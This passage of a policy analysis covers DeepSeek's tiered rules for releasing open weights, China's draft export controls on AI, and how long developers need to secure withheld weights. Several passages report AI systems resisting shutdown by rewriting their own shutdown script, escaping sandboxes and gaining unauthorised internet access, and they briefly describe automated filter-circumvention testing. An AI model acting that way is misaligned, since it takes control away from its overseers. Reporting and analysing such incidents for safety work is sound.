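Before DeepSeek publishes a model, it also has to test it with the service-level safeguards switched off. The aim is to test roughly what an outsider would get from the weights, according to *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (Zhao Pengchao 赵鹏超, 2026). DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, to assess the August version of V4-Pro. In one test, ChinaTechNews reports, the model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's safeguards and 12% with them. People who run the downloaded model do not get those safeguards, though they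 can add their own.

Switching off a model's filters is a fairly mild test. OpenAI came closer to what a determined attacker would do when it made worst-case versions of gpt-oss. News accounts of DeepSeek's policy do not mention a test of that kind.

### The three tiers

DeepSeek compares each new model with the strongest models anyone can download and the leading models that companies offer only through an API, then places the new model in one of three tiers.

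| Tier | Compared with existing models | What DeepSeek needs before it publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Weaker than the strongest open-weight model | The usual safety assessment |
| L2 | At least as strong as the best open-weight model, but weaker than the leading closed ones | A red-line analysis, measures to reduce the risk and approval from the company's ethics committee |
| L3 | At least as strong as the leading closed models | A red-line analysis that finds a documented safety margin, and the committee's approval |

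For L2 models, Cheng adds that DeepSeek should favour measures that still work after the model is downloaded and should consider a staged release. It is unclear what the stages would be. DeepSeek might offer hosted access first, which would keep the weights on its own machines. Giving the weights to a few trusted partners first would instead risk a leak like the ones Meta and Mistral had.

A *red line* is a level of risk that DeepSeek has decided not to reach. The red-line analysis estimates how much risk would remain after all the safeguards and how far that is from the line. DeepSeek based its red lines on a framework from Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Guancha reports five kinds of red line across the four areas, each depending on where the model would run, who might misuse it and what it would enable them to do. DeepSeek also has to record how severe and likely each harm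 is, how uncertain those estimates are, and how much the new model would add to the risk from existing models.

DeepSeek sets the tier separately for each area and ignores the model's overall ranking. For example, a new model could be L1 in biology and manipulation because it is worse than existing open models, L2 in loss of control because it is slightly better than them at the relevant skills, and L3 in hacking because it is as good as the best closed models. DeepSeek could not publish this model without a documented safety margin for hacking, even if its average score were unremarkable.

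Because the tiers depend on other companies' models, a model's tier can change even if the model doesn't. If Moonshot published a model with better hacking skills than DeepSeek's L2 model, DeepSeek's would fall to L1 in that area. This is partly reasonable, because a second model adds less danger when people can already download a stronger one. But one careless release by a competitor also makes it easier for DeepSeek to publish its own model.

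DeepSeek would often be in L2 if it kept leading the open-weight field, because a model is at least L2 in any area where it is the best open one. L3 may be less common for now. AsiaOne reports that American chip controls have helped Anthropic and OpenAI stay ahead, although Chinese developers are narrowing the gap. A Chinese model could still match the leaders in one area long before it matched them overall.

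A developer following these rules would have trouble planning its security. It may not know which tier a model belongs in until testing is finished, and a withheld model might become publishable a few months later because competitors have caught up. How long DeepSeek kept a model private would then depend partly on other companies' progress.

### Who decides, and what outsiders can check

The ethics committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs, drawn from DeepSeek's management and its security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It can also invite outside experts. According to ChinaTechNews, DeepSeek also requires its safety-testing teams to be independent of the teams that manage releases. That rule is useful, but the committee itself includes managers and product staff with a commercial interest in the decision.

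DeepSeek's commercial interests could bias its safety assessment in either direction. The attention that a strong open release brings might lead it to see a safety margin where there is hardly any. If it would rather be the model's only seller, it could use an L3 rating to justify keeping the weights private. Outsiders would struggle to tell a safety decision from a commercial one because DeepSeek records the safety margin internally. ChinaTechNews notes that the company relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits and has not promised to publish its full analyses for the top tier.

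DeepSeek promised to publish a *model card*, a short document describing the model, with every release of a general-purpose model. The card is supposed to confirm that DeepSeek assessed the model under the policy, list the risks it covered, summarise the test results and give its reasons for publishing. Readers would therefore learn that DeepSeek had found an L3 model safe enough, but perhaps not how far the model was from the safety limit.

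If DeepSeek decides that the remaining risk is too high, it can pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous abilities, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). Each option can leave DeepSeek with private weights to protect. A paused model is finished and ready to use, and the original may still exist after DeepSeek publishes a safer version. DeepSeek could delete the dangerous copy but might want to keep it for research or later training.

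### The promise to prevent theft

In Cheng's account of the policy, DeepSeek's promise to guard against theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release is a single sentence. Including unauthorised release is sensible, since it would cover an employee who uploads a model the committee has not approved. DeepSeek also bases the promise on harm to society, which a company considering only its own losses would tend to neglect.

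The commitment is otherwise very general. Cheng does not report how many employees can copy unreleased weights, whether the company encrypts them or whether anyone outside it checks. Three English-language accounts omit the commitment: ChinaTechNews' article, TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) and Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026).

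In the published accounts, DeepSeek's security also does not seem to depend on a model's tier. An L3 model that DeepSeek has decided is too dangerous to publish needs much stronger protection than an L1 model due for release next week. Google DeepMind recommends higher security levels for more capable models for this reason. DeepSeek may have a similar internal rule, but it has not disclosed one.

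### The document disappears

On 4 December, the day after DeepSeek published the summary, Guancha noticed that it was gone from the company's website. Guancha printed screenshots of the transparency page from both days and described the summary from copies that social media users had saved.

DeepSeek is not known to have restored the document or explained its removal. A 6 December ChinaTechNews article still describes the summary as published on DeepSeek's site and does not mention its removal. That is probably an oversight, and it is weak evidence that the document was restored.

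DeepSeek may have taken the summary down to correct a mistake or because an official objected to something in it. It may also have disliked the reaction, since Guancha reports that some developers feared the end of DeepSeek's open releases. No public evidence supports any of these explanations.

DeepSeek may still be following the policy, since Zhao describes the removed document as a public summary of an internal framework. But it is harder to hold DeepSeek to a promise it no longer displays. The first good test may be the model card for V4.1-Pro, the larger model DeepSeek has said is coming. If the card includes the promised confirmation and reasons for release, DeepSeek is probably still using the policy.

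### The draft export catalogue

China's government can already legally restrict technology exports through a catalogue of sensitive technologies, which it divides into prohibited and restricted ones. The commerce ministry explained in July 2025 that companies may not export prohibited technologies and need a licence to export restricted ones. Companies can export technologies outside the catalogue freely but have to register the contract.

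On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue (商务部, 2026). Of these, 23 concern AI models, agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own), computing clusters and information processing, and the rest concern biomedicine and solar power. The ministries want to prohibit 14 and restrict the other 26.

The prohibited group includes technology that uses AI to generate and alter malicious code. 华尔街见闻's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026) gives two more examples: models trained on China's "core data" (the most sensitive class in Chinese data law) and high-performance agents built mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work. Most commercial chatbots would probably fall outside all three descriptions.

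The restricted group matters more to companies such as Alibaba. It includes AI-assisted technology for finding software flaws. 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) reports that it also includes models with more than two trillion parameters. If that threshold counts all of a model's parameters, as such figures usually do, it would cover Qwen4-Max (2.4 trillion) but not DeepSeek's V4-Pro (1.6 trillion). The downloadable version of Qwen3.8-Max is also above the threshold, but the ministry has exempted technology that is already public.

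A model's size is easy to check but a poor measure of danger, since a newer model can outperform a much larger, older one, as V4-Flash did. A DeepSeek model with 1.6 trillion parameters could be too good at hacking under the company's own policy but still fall below the government's size limit. The separate entry for technology that finds software flaws might cover such a model, depending on how the final text defines that technology.

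### Whether a first release would need a licence

The ministry's spokesperson said the main test is whether restricted technology moves out of China. The table shows how this would apply to a restricted model.

| What the developer does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Sells foreigners access through an API, a website or an app | Outside the controls |
| Supplies a lightweight version that runs on a user's device | Outside the controls |
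| Shares weights that are already public | Outside the controls |
| Publishes new weights for the first time | Covered, with simplified procedures such as automatic licensing |
| Installs the model on its own cloud abroad | Covered, and may qualify for the same procedures |
| Installs the model on a foreign customer's machines | Covered, and probably needs an ordinary licence |

A developer publishing a new restricted model would probably need a licence but should get one quickly. The exemption for public technology could not apply to a first release, because the weights are private until then. The ministry lists open-sourcing among the cases eligible for automatic licensing and says companies should generally be able to export as soon as they file. Once the weights are public, the exemption would apply to anyone who passes them on.

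A smaller model that does not fit any entry in the catalogue would not need a licence. The ministry has not said what happens if a company wants to publish a model in the prohibited group. Because nobody may export such a model, a quick licence would be of little use, and the company would presumably have to keep the weights in China.

These rules make hosted access slightly simpler than publication. Alibaba could sell foreigners access to Qwen4-Max without an export licence, but would have to file an application before publishing its weights. Filing is a small burden if approval is automatic. Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max without open weights a month after the draft appeared, but it had kept nearly all its earlier Max models closed, so the timing is weak evidence that the draft influenced the decision.

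The rules could also affect where a company keeps a withheld model. A developer would probably need an ordinary licence to put a restricted model in a rented Malaysian data centre, and would tell officials in its application where the copy was going, so companies might keep fewer copies abroad. But the ministry set no requirements for protecting those copies, and the export rules would not make weights stored inside China harder to steal.

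Models that Chinese companies train abroad are harder to classify. If Alibaba trained a model in Malaysia, the weights would be created outside China and might never be exported from it. But the company would usually have exported the training code, so it might need a licence for that instead.

### Registration and the wait for a final list

The ministry began collecting information before the catalogue was final. Since 16 October, companies have had to register before exporting any of the listed technologies, and the requirement also covers exports that were already under way. On the registration form, they must state the exporter, recipient, destination country, purpose and approximate price. Companies have to decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list.

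It is less clear whether a company must register before it publishes new weights. The announcement requires registration when a company transfers ownership of a technology abroad, licenses people abroad to use it or comes under foreign control, and the ministry can add other cases. An Apache or MIT licence permits people abroad to use a model, so a cautious company might register. But the form requires a recipient and a price, which suggests the ministry designed it for ordinary deals. A company that publishes weights for free cannot list everyone who will download them.

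The public could comment on the draft until 15 November. No final list is known to have appeared by early December, so the registration requirement presumably still applies. Earlier revisions suggest that the final list could take months. The ministry published a draft on battery technology in January 2025 and the final version that July, and the revision before that took almost a year. The size threshold and the simplified procedures could both change before the list is final.

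### The July talks

Reports of private talks in July 2026 describe much tougher ideas than those in the October draft. According to AsiaOne, Reuters reported that month that officials had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai whether to restrict foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. Cheung and Wang describe the idea of making leaks a national security offence, which came from the same talks.

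Neither idea appears in the ministry's October announcement or its published answers. The controls do not cover hosted access, so foreigners could still use even a restricted model through an API. Officials may have dropped the stricter proposals after hearing from companies, or may be saving them for another law. The ministry says it consulted major companies before publishing the draft, but it has not published what they said.

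China can already prosecute many leaks. A 2021 change to its criminal law made it a specific offence to steal trade secrets for foreign organisations or illegally supply secrets to them, and ordinary trade-secret law covers other cases. A national security offence would probably carry heavier penalties and involve the security services more. It could also apply to an employee who leaks a model a week before its official release, even if the company could lawfully publish the same file with an automatic licence.

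### Openness or tiered control

Two readings of Beijing's intentions fit most of this evidence. One is that the government still wants Chinese companies to publish their models and is restricting only a few unusually sensitive technologies. At the opening of the 2026 World AI Conference, Xi Jinping said that countries should "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing". The ministry's draft is consistent with that statement, since it exempts public technology and promises quick approval for new open releases.

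The government has practical reasons to support openness. AsiaOne notes that Chinese models have gained users abroad because they are cheap and increasingly capable. Free weights help them spread. The ministry also promised easier technology exports for joint work among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization. China would find it harder to present itself as a generous technology partner if it withheld its best models from other countries.

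Beijing may instead be building a system in which most models stay open but the most capable ones need permission. Cheung and Wang see signs of such tiered governance, and the ministry says its simplified procedures reflect a graded approach. The draft already separates prohibited technologies, restricted ones and those that companies can export freely. AsiaOne reports that Anthropic's Mythos model worried officials in Beijing by showing how much AI could strengthen cyberattacks. That concern gives the government a reason to be more careful with the next generation of Chinese models.

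China has used its export catalogue strategically before. In August 2020, while the Trump administration was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, China added some recommendation algorithms to the restricted list, so ByteDance needed Beijing's permission to include its algorithm in a sale. An automatic licence for open weights could give officials similar control if they began to delay applications or ask for changes to the models.

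The two readings are compatible in the short run, because the government can approve almost every open release today and still want the power to stop one later. The published draft supports the first reading better than the July reports do, and it deserves more weight because it is an official text and the talks may have led nowhere. But the draft would also give officials advance notice that a company is about to publish a very large model, which they have lacked until now.

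A new open release above two trillion parameters would provide better evidence once the final rules are in force. If officials approved it within days, the licensing system would look like mostly a formality. If they approved weak models quickly but delayed one with strong hacking capabilities, companies would have to plan for the possibility that a model they meant to publish would stay on their servers.

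## Whether protection can be added after a decision to withhold

A developer can decide in an afternoon to keep a model private, but securing the weights takes months or years. Alibaba went from an open flagship to a closed one in about three months. DeepSeek could switch even faster, because under its December policy a bad test result just before launch might stop it from publishing a finished model. A developer in that position has to rely on its existing security for at least the first few weeks.

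### How long the work takes

RAND warned in 2024 that protecting weights adequately would require much more investment, "starting today". The best public record since then of how long the work takes comes from Anthropic, which does not publish its weights. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), its security team began a company-wide drive in early April 2026. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused work on most new features. Most teams had met their targets by early summer, two or three months later.

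Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company began adding stronger protection for weights before any of its models required it. Without that head start, a developer used to publishing its weights would probably need longer than Anthropic did, even with as many engineers.

The table lists the main jobs. Where it gives no published date, the estimate is a guess from the kind of work involved.

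| Job | What the developer has to do | How long it might take |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory of copies | Find every copy of the weights, including backups and copies on rented machines | Probably weeks, or longer if nobody kept records |
| Access limits | Reduce the number of people and programs that can reach the weights | Part of Anthropic's drive of two to three months |
| Controlled outbound transfer | Stop data from leaving the training cluster without approval | Part of the same drive |
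| Monitoring | Record activity on all important systems and search it for intruders | Anthropic aims to have central records by 1 January 2027 |
| Staff vetting | Check the people who keep access, and repeat the checks | Probably months |
| Hardware protection | Buy suitable machines, isolate them and secure the building | Years for SL5, probably less for lower levels |

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* targets 1 July 2027 for a broader round of hardening, about a year after most teams finished the spring drive. A developer that looks closely at its systems may also find far more to fix than it expected. Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026) reports that Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

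Estimates of the time needed to reach SL5 run to several years. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on buildings, hardware purchases and organisational skills because developers have to plan these years ahead. In *Security*, Thiergart (2025) described a task force of about 40 people that wanted to make SL5 an option for American laboratories within three years. The Washington think tank IFP has proposed a government-led effort lasting two to three years. Nobody has yet shown that a frontier developer can reach SL5 on such a schedule. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, predicts that without a special effort, SL5 will probably arrive only after AI can automate AI research.

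A determined company can apparently make progress on some of the hardest security measures faster than it expects, but it still needs months. In May 2026, Anthropic postponed the first phase of its research on extreme security by four and a half months to put more people on ordinary hardening. At the time, it also doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October, it had built a prototype of its main workflows under very strict security and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon, although it had put less work into physical security.

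### What a late start cannot fix

A developer can't recall a copy that has already left its control, as Meta found with LLaMA. RAND counts at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of models that were among the best of their time.

Training also produces many checkpoints, and the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* points out that each one is a portable copy of the model. A team that expects to publish the model in two weeks has little reason to record where each checkpoint goes. This is an inference from incentives, because nobody outside DeepSeek or Alibaba knows how well those companies track their checkpoints.

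An intruder may also already be inside when the developer tightens its security. The hackers who tampered with SolarWinds' network software in 2020 spent months inside US government departments and large companies before anyone noticed. No public evidence shows a similar intruder at DeepSeek or Alibaba, so the risk to them is inferred. New rules about who may copy the weights might not stop an intruder who uses a real administrator's login. Better security also would not remove a backdoor that the intruder had planted during training.

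Even then, adding a strict limit on outgoing data could stop a theft if the thief has not yet copied the whole file. Detecting a theft in progress is harder. The Foundation for American Innovation warns that monitoring methods which work in an ordinary office network may not cope with the amount of data moving through an AI data centre.

Research habits would probably be the slowest thing to change after a decision to withhold a model. DeepSeek's researchers are used to publishing and would probably keep sharing freely for a while, though this is a guess from their past behaviour. If the company suddenly forbade this, some might leave. Know-how is also harder to contain than weights, as RAND observes in a report on protecting the ideas behind AI models.

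### When preparing early pays

Suppose a developer would lose $180 million if someone stole a withheld model, and early preparation cuts the chance of theft from 10% to 4%. If the developer does withhold the model, preparation saves it an average of 6% × $180 million, or $10.8 million. If it publishes early instead, assume for now that the preparation saves nothing. Preparing is worthwhile when

chance of withholding × fall in the chance of theft × loss from theft > cost of preparing

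If preparation costs $3 million, the break-even chance of withholding is 3 ÷ 10.8, or about 28%. The table changes one part of the example at a time.

| Change to the example | Average saving if the developer withholds | Break-even chance of withholding |
|---|---|---|
| None | $10.8 million | 28% |
| Preparation costs $1.5 million | $10.8 million | 14% |
| Preparation costs $6 million | $10.8 million | 56% |
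| Protection cuts the chance of theft only to 7% | $5.4 million | 56% |
| Protection cuts it to 2% | $14.4 million | 21% |
| The chance starts at 20% and falls to 8% | $21.6 million | 14% |
| The developer would lose only $90 million | $5.4 million | 56% |
| The theft would also do $100 million of damage to other people | $16.8 million | 18% |

In the original example, preparation that costs more than $10.8 million isn't worth buying, even for a developer that is certain to withhold the model.

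The calculation so far assumes that a developer that doesn't prepare early never improves its security. Suppose it can instead start on the day it decides to withhold, for the same $3 million, but the late start means the chance of theft falls only to 7%. This saves $5.4 million, or $2.4 million after the cost of protection. The advantage of preparing early, before subtracting its cost, then falls from $10.8 million to $8.4 million, and the break-even chance of withholding rises to about 36%. The case for preparing early therefore depends heavily on how much less effective late protection is. If late protection worked just as well for the same price, preparing early would never beat waiting.

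However, most of the same measures also protect the training data and recipe. If losing those would cost $40 million, as in the earlier example of shared systems, cutting the chance of theft by six percentage points saves an expected $2.4 million whether or not the developer releases the weights. The possibility of withholding then has to justify only $0.6 million of the $3 million, and the break-even chance of withholding falls to about 6%.

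Alibaba has kept nearly all its Max models closed, so on these figures it should already be paying for strong protection. The case is less clear for DeepSeek, which has published its main models so far. A reasonable estimate of the chance that it withholds the next one might be 10%. That would be too low to justify preparing to protect the weights alone, but high enough if the recipe and data need protecting too.

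### Waiting until the protection is ready

A developer that is late with security can delay its next model until it catches up. Anthropic announced such a delay on 30 November 2026. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had moved pretraining of its next model from November to January to "improve the security guarding its model weights and the quality of its alignment", according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). The company is reassigning more than 100 technical staff to alignment, security and related work, in addition to the dozens it had already moved. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the delay could grow if Anthropic is not satisfied with its progress by January.

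Delaying training protects weights better than delaying a launch, because a model that doesn't exist yet has no checkpoints to steal. If DeepSeek finished a model and then postponed its release, the weights would stay on its servers throughout the delay. Anthropic has delayed both training and launches. Johnson quotes Amodei as saying that it postponed the general release of new models and limited its staff's use of one of them. Those measures gave it time to improve its monitoring and its defences against misuse, but the finished weights still needed protection.

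Waiting can cost more than the theft it prevents. If the developer in the example launches six weeks late and its model still becomes outdated on the same date, it loses 42 days worth at least $1 million each, or at least $42 million, to save $10.8 million. If it counts only its own losses, the developer should accept a delay of no more than about 11 days. A longer delay makes sense if rivals slow down too, or if the developer also counts the harm a thief could do to other people.

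Anthropic can probably wait more easily than a Chinese developer competing with several close rivals. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that the company has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission. Rojas reports that smaller experiments have continued during the delay and should recover some of the lost time, though Amodei expects them to recover "far from all" of it. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news. But one day's share price is poor evidence of how much a delay harms a developer, and customers who expect a free model might react worse to a delay by DeepSeek.

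OpenAI's pauses are a weaker comparison because their purpose was not to prevent weight theft. In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused its most advanced training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, an isolated test environment. OpenAI paused again in September after an internal model got around security controls and gained unauthorised internet access, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* describes this as the second pause in three months. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day as Amodei's essay, OpenAI argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

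The pauses still show that a leading developer can stop a major training run at short notice and move people to safety work. Yicai reports that OpenAI said the September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Some of the resulting work may also help protect weights, because network controls that stop a model from getting out can also stop a thief from sending files out.

A developer that doesn't want to wait could rent secure machines, but someone would have to build them first. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) argues that companies could already use proven technology to build SL5 facilities for running finished models. RAND recommends these facilities mainly for national security and emergency response, so they would not suit a chatbot with millions of users. They also would not protect a model while the developer was training it elsewhere.

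DeepSeek would have to choose its cloud provider carefully. Alibaba is the obvious choice but also a direct rival. China Mobile and China Telecom, which have invested in DeepSeek, run large cloud businesses and might be more acceptable, though using them would put the weights on machines that state-owned companies control. It is unclear whether any of the three could offer a developer SL3 or SL4 protection.

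The cheapest option for a developer whose security isn't ready is to keep publishing. If it wanted to withhold a model only to earn more, it could release that model and withhold the next one, charging for access once its security is ready. This doesn't work if the model is too dangerous to release or the government has forbidden its export. The developer could then delete the weights or keep them offline and give very few people access, but either would give up most of the revenue that made the model worth training.

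### Meta's move to closed models

Meta is the closest example of a large open-weight developer that changed direction. It published the weights of its main Llama models until April 2025. That July, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the company would need to be careful about what it open-sourced. In April 2026, Meta launched Muse Spark without publishing the weights. Alexandr Wang, the head of Meta's new AI laboratory, said the team had rebuilt its infrastructure, architecture and data pipelines over nine months.

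Meta therefore had more than eight months between signalling the change and launching a closed model, and it could design new systems with secrecy in mind. No theft of Muse Spark is publicly known. This supports the view that a developer can add protection later if it changes policy before training the model it means to withhold. The evidence is thin, because a spy would not announce a theft and it is unclear how much Meta changed its security. Meta also had large data centres and an experienced security department from the start, so its case is little evidence of how well a small developer could protect a model it had already trained before deciding to withhold it.

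### Alibaba and DeepSeek

Alibaba resembles Meta more than DeepSeek does. It owns its cloud, employs many security specialists and has guarded closed Max models since January 2025. The research firm IDC estimates that Alibaba Cloud has 46.6% of China's market for hosted language models, according to Yicai, so the company has plenty of practice running models for outside customers. If Alibaba decided tomorrow to withhold another model, it could probably protect it with the controls it already uses for Qwen4-Max.

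Alibaba's size also slows it down, because it has more machines to secure and more administrators to check. If DeepSeek stopped using a model, it might collect the copies and lock them away faster than Alibaba could. But if DeepSeek wanted to sell access while keeping the weights secret, it would have to add protection to serving machines that have so far mostly run public weights.

Alibaba could therefore probably switch faster if it wanted to keep earning money from the model. This judgment is based on the companies' structures, since neither has published a timetable for raising its security.

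### AI-assisted intrusion

AI is making some kinds of hacking faster, which may leave less time to add protection. Caixin's *Anthropic和Open AI同日发声关注AI安全 Anthropic暂停新模型训练至少六周* (2026) notes that AI intrusions have recently caused frequent security incidents around the world. Anthropic reported on 30 July that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during testing, after a mistake in an outside company's test environment let them reach the internet. In another case, OpenAI's models escaped a sealed sandbox through a previously unknown flaw.

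None of these incidents is known to have involved stolen weights. But they show that models can break into some systems without a human directing each step, which suggests that a thief could use similar models to look for a way into a developer's network. Anthropic now plans for attacks that use its own or other companies' models. It began its April drive partly because its Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers.

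A test of a different kind of defence suggests that automation can save an attacker a lot of time. Anthropic built an automated system to get past the filters that stop its models from helping with biological weapons. The system matched or beat the best human attempt in all 24 comparisons and took 24 to 48 hours, while the human contests had lasted weeks or months. However, breaking into a guarded network and copying out a huge file is a different task, and limits on outgoing data would slow an AI attacker as much as a human one.

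Defenders can use the same tools. Anthropic has its models search its own sandboxes for weaknesses before someone else finds them. Chinese developers that have limited their models' attack skills may be at a disadvantage here, though Alibaba is probably less affected because it kept the training data about finding and fixing flaws.

AI can make a late start much riskier even if it doesn't make any single attack unstoppable. Suppose the chance of theft is 10% over a model's 180-day life, spread evenly, and the developer needs 90 days to secure the weights. The developer then faces a 5% chance of losing them before the work is finished. If AI doubles the rate of successful attacks, that chance rises to 10%. To bring it back to 5%, the developer would have to finish in 45 days, which is less time than Anthropic's spring drive took.
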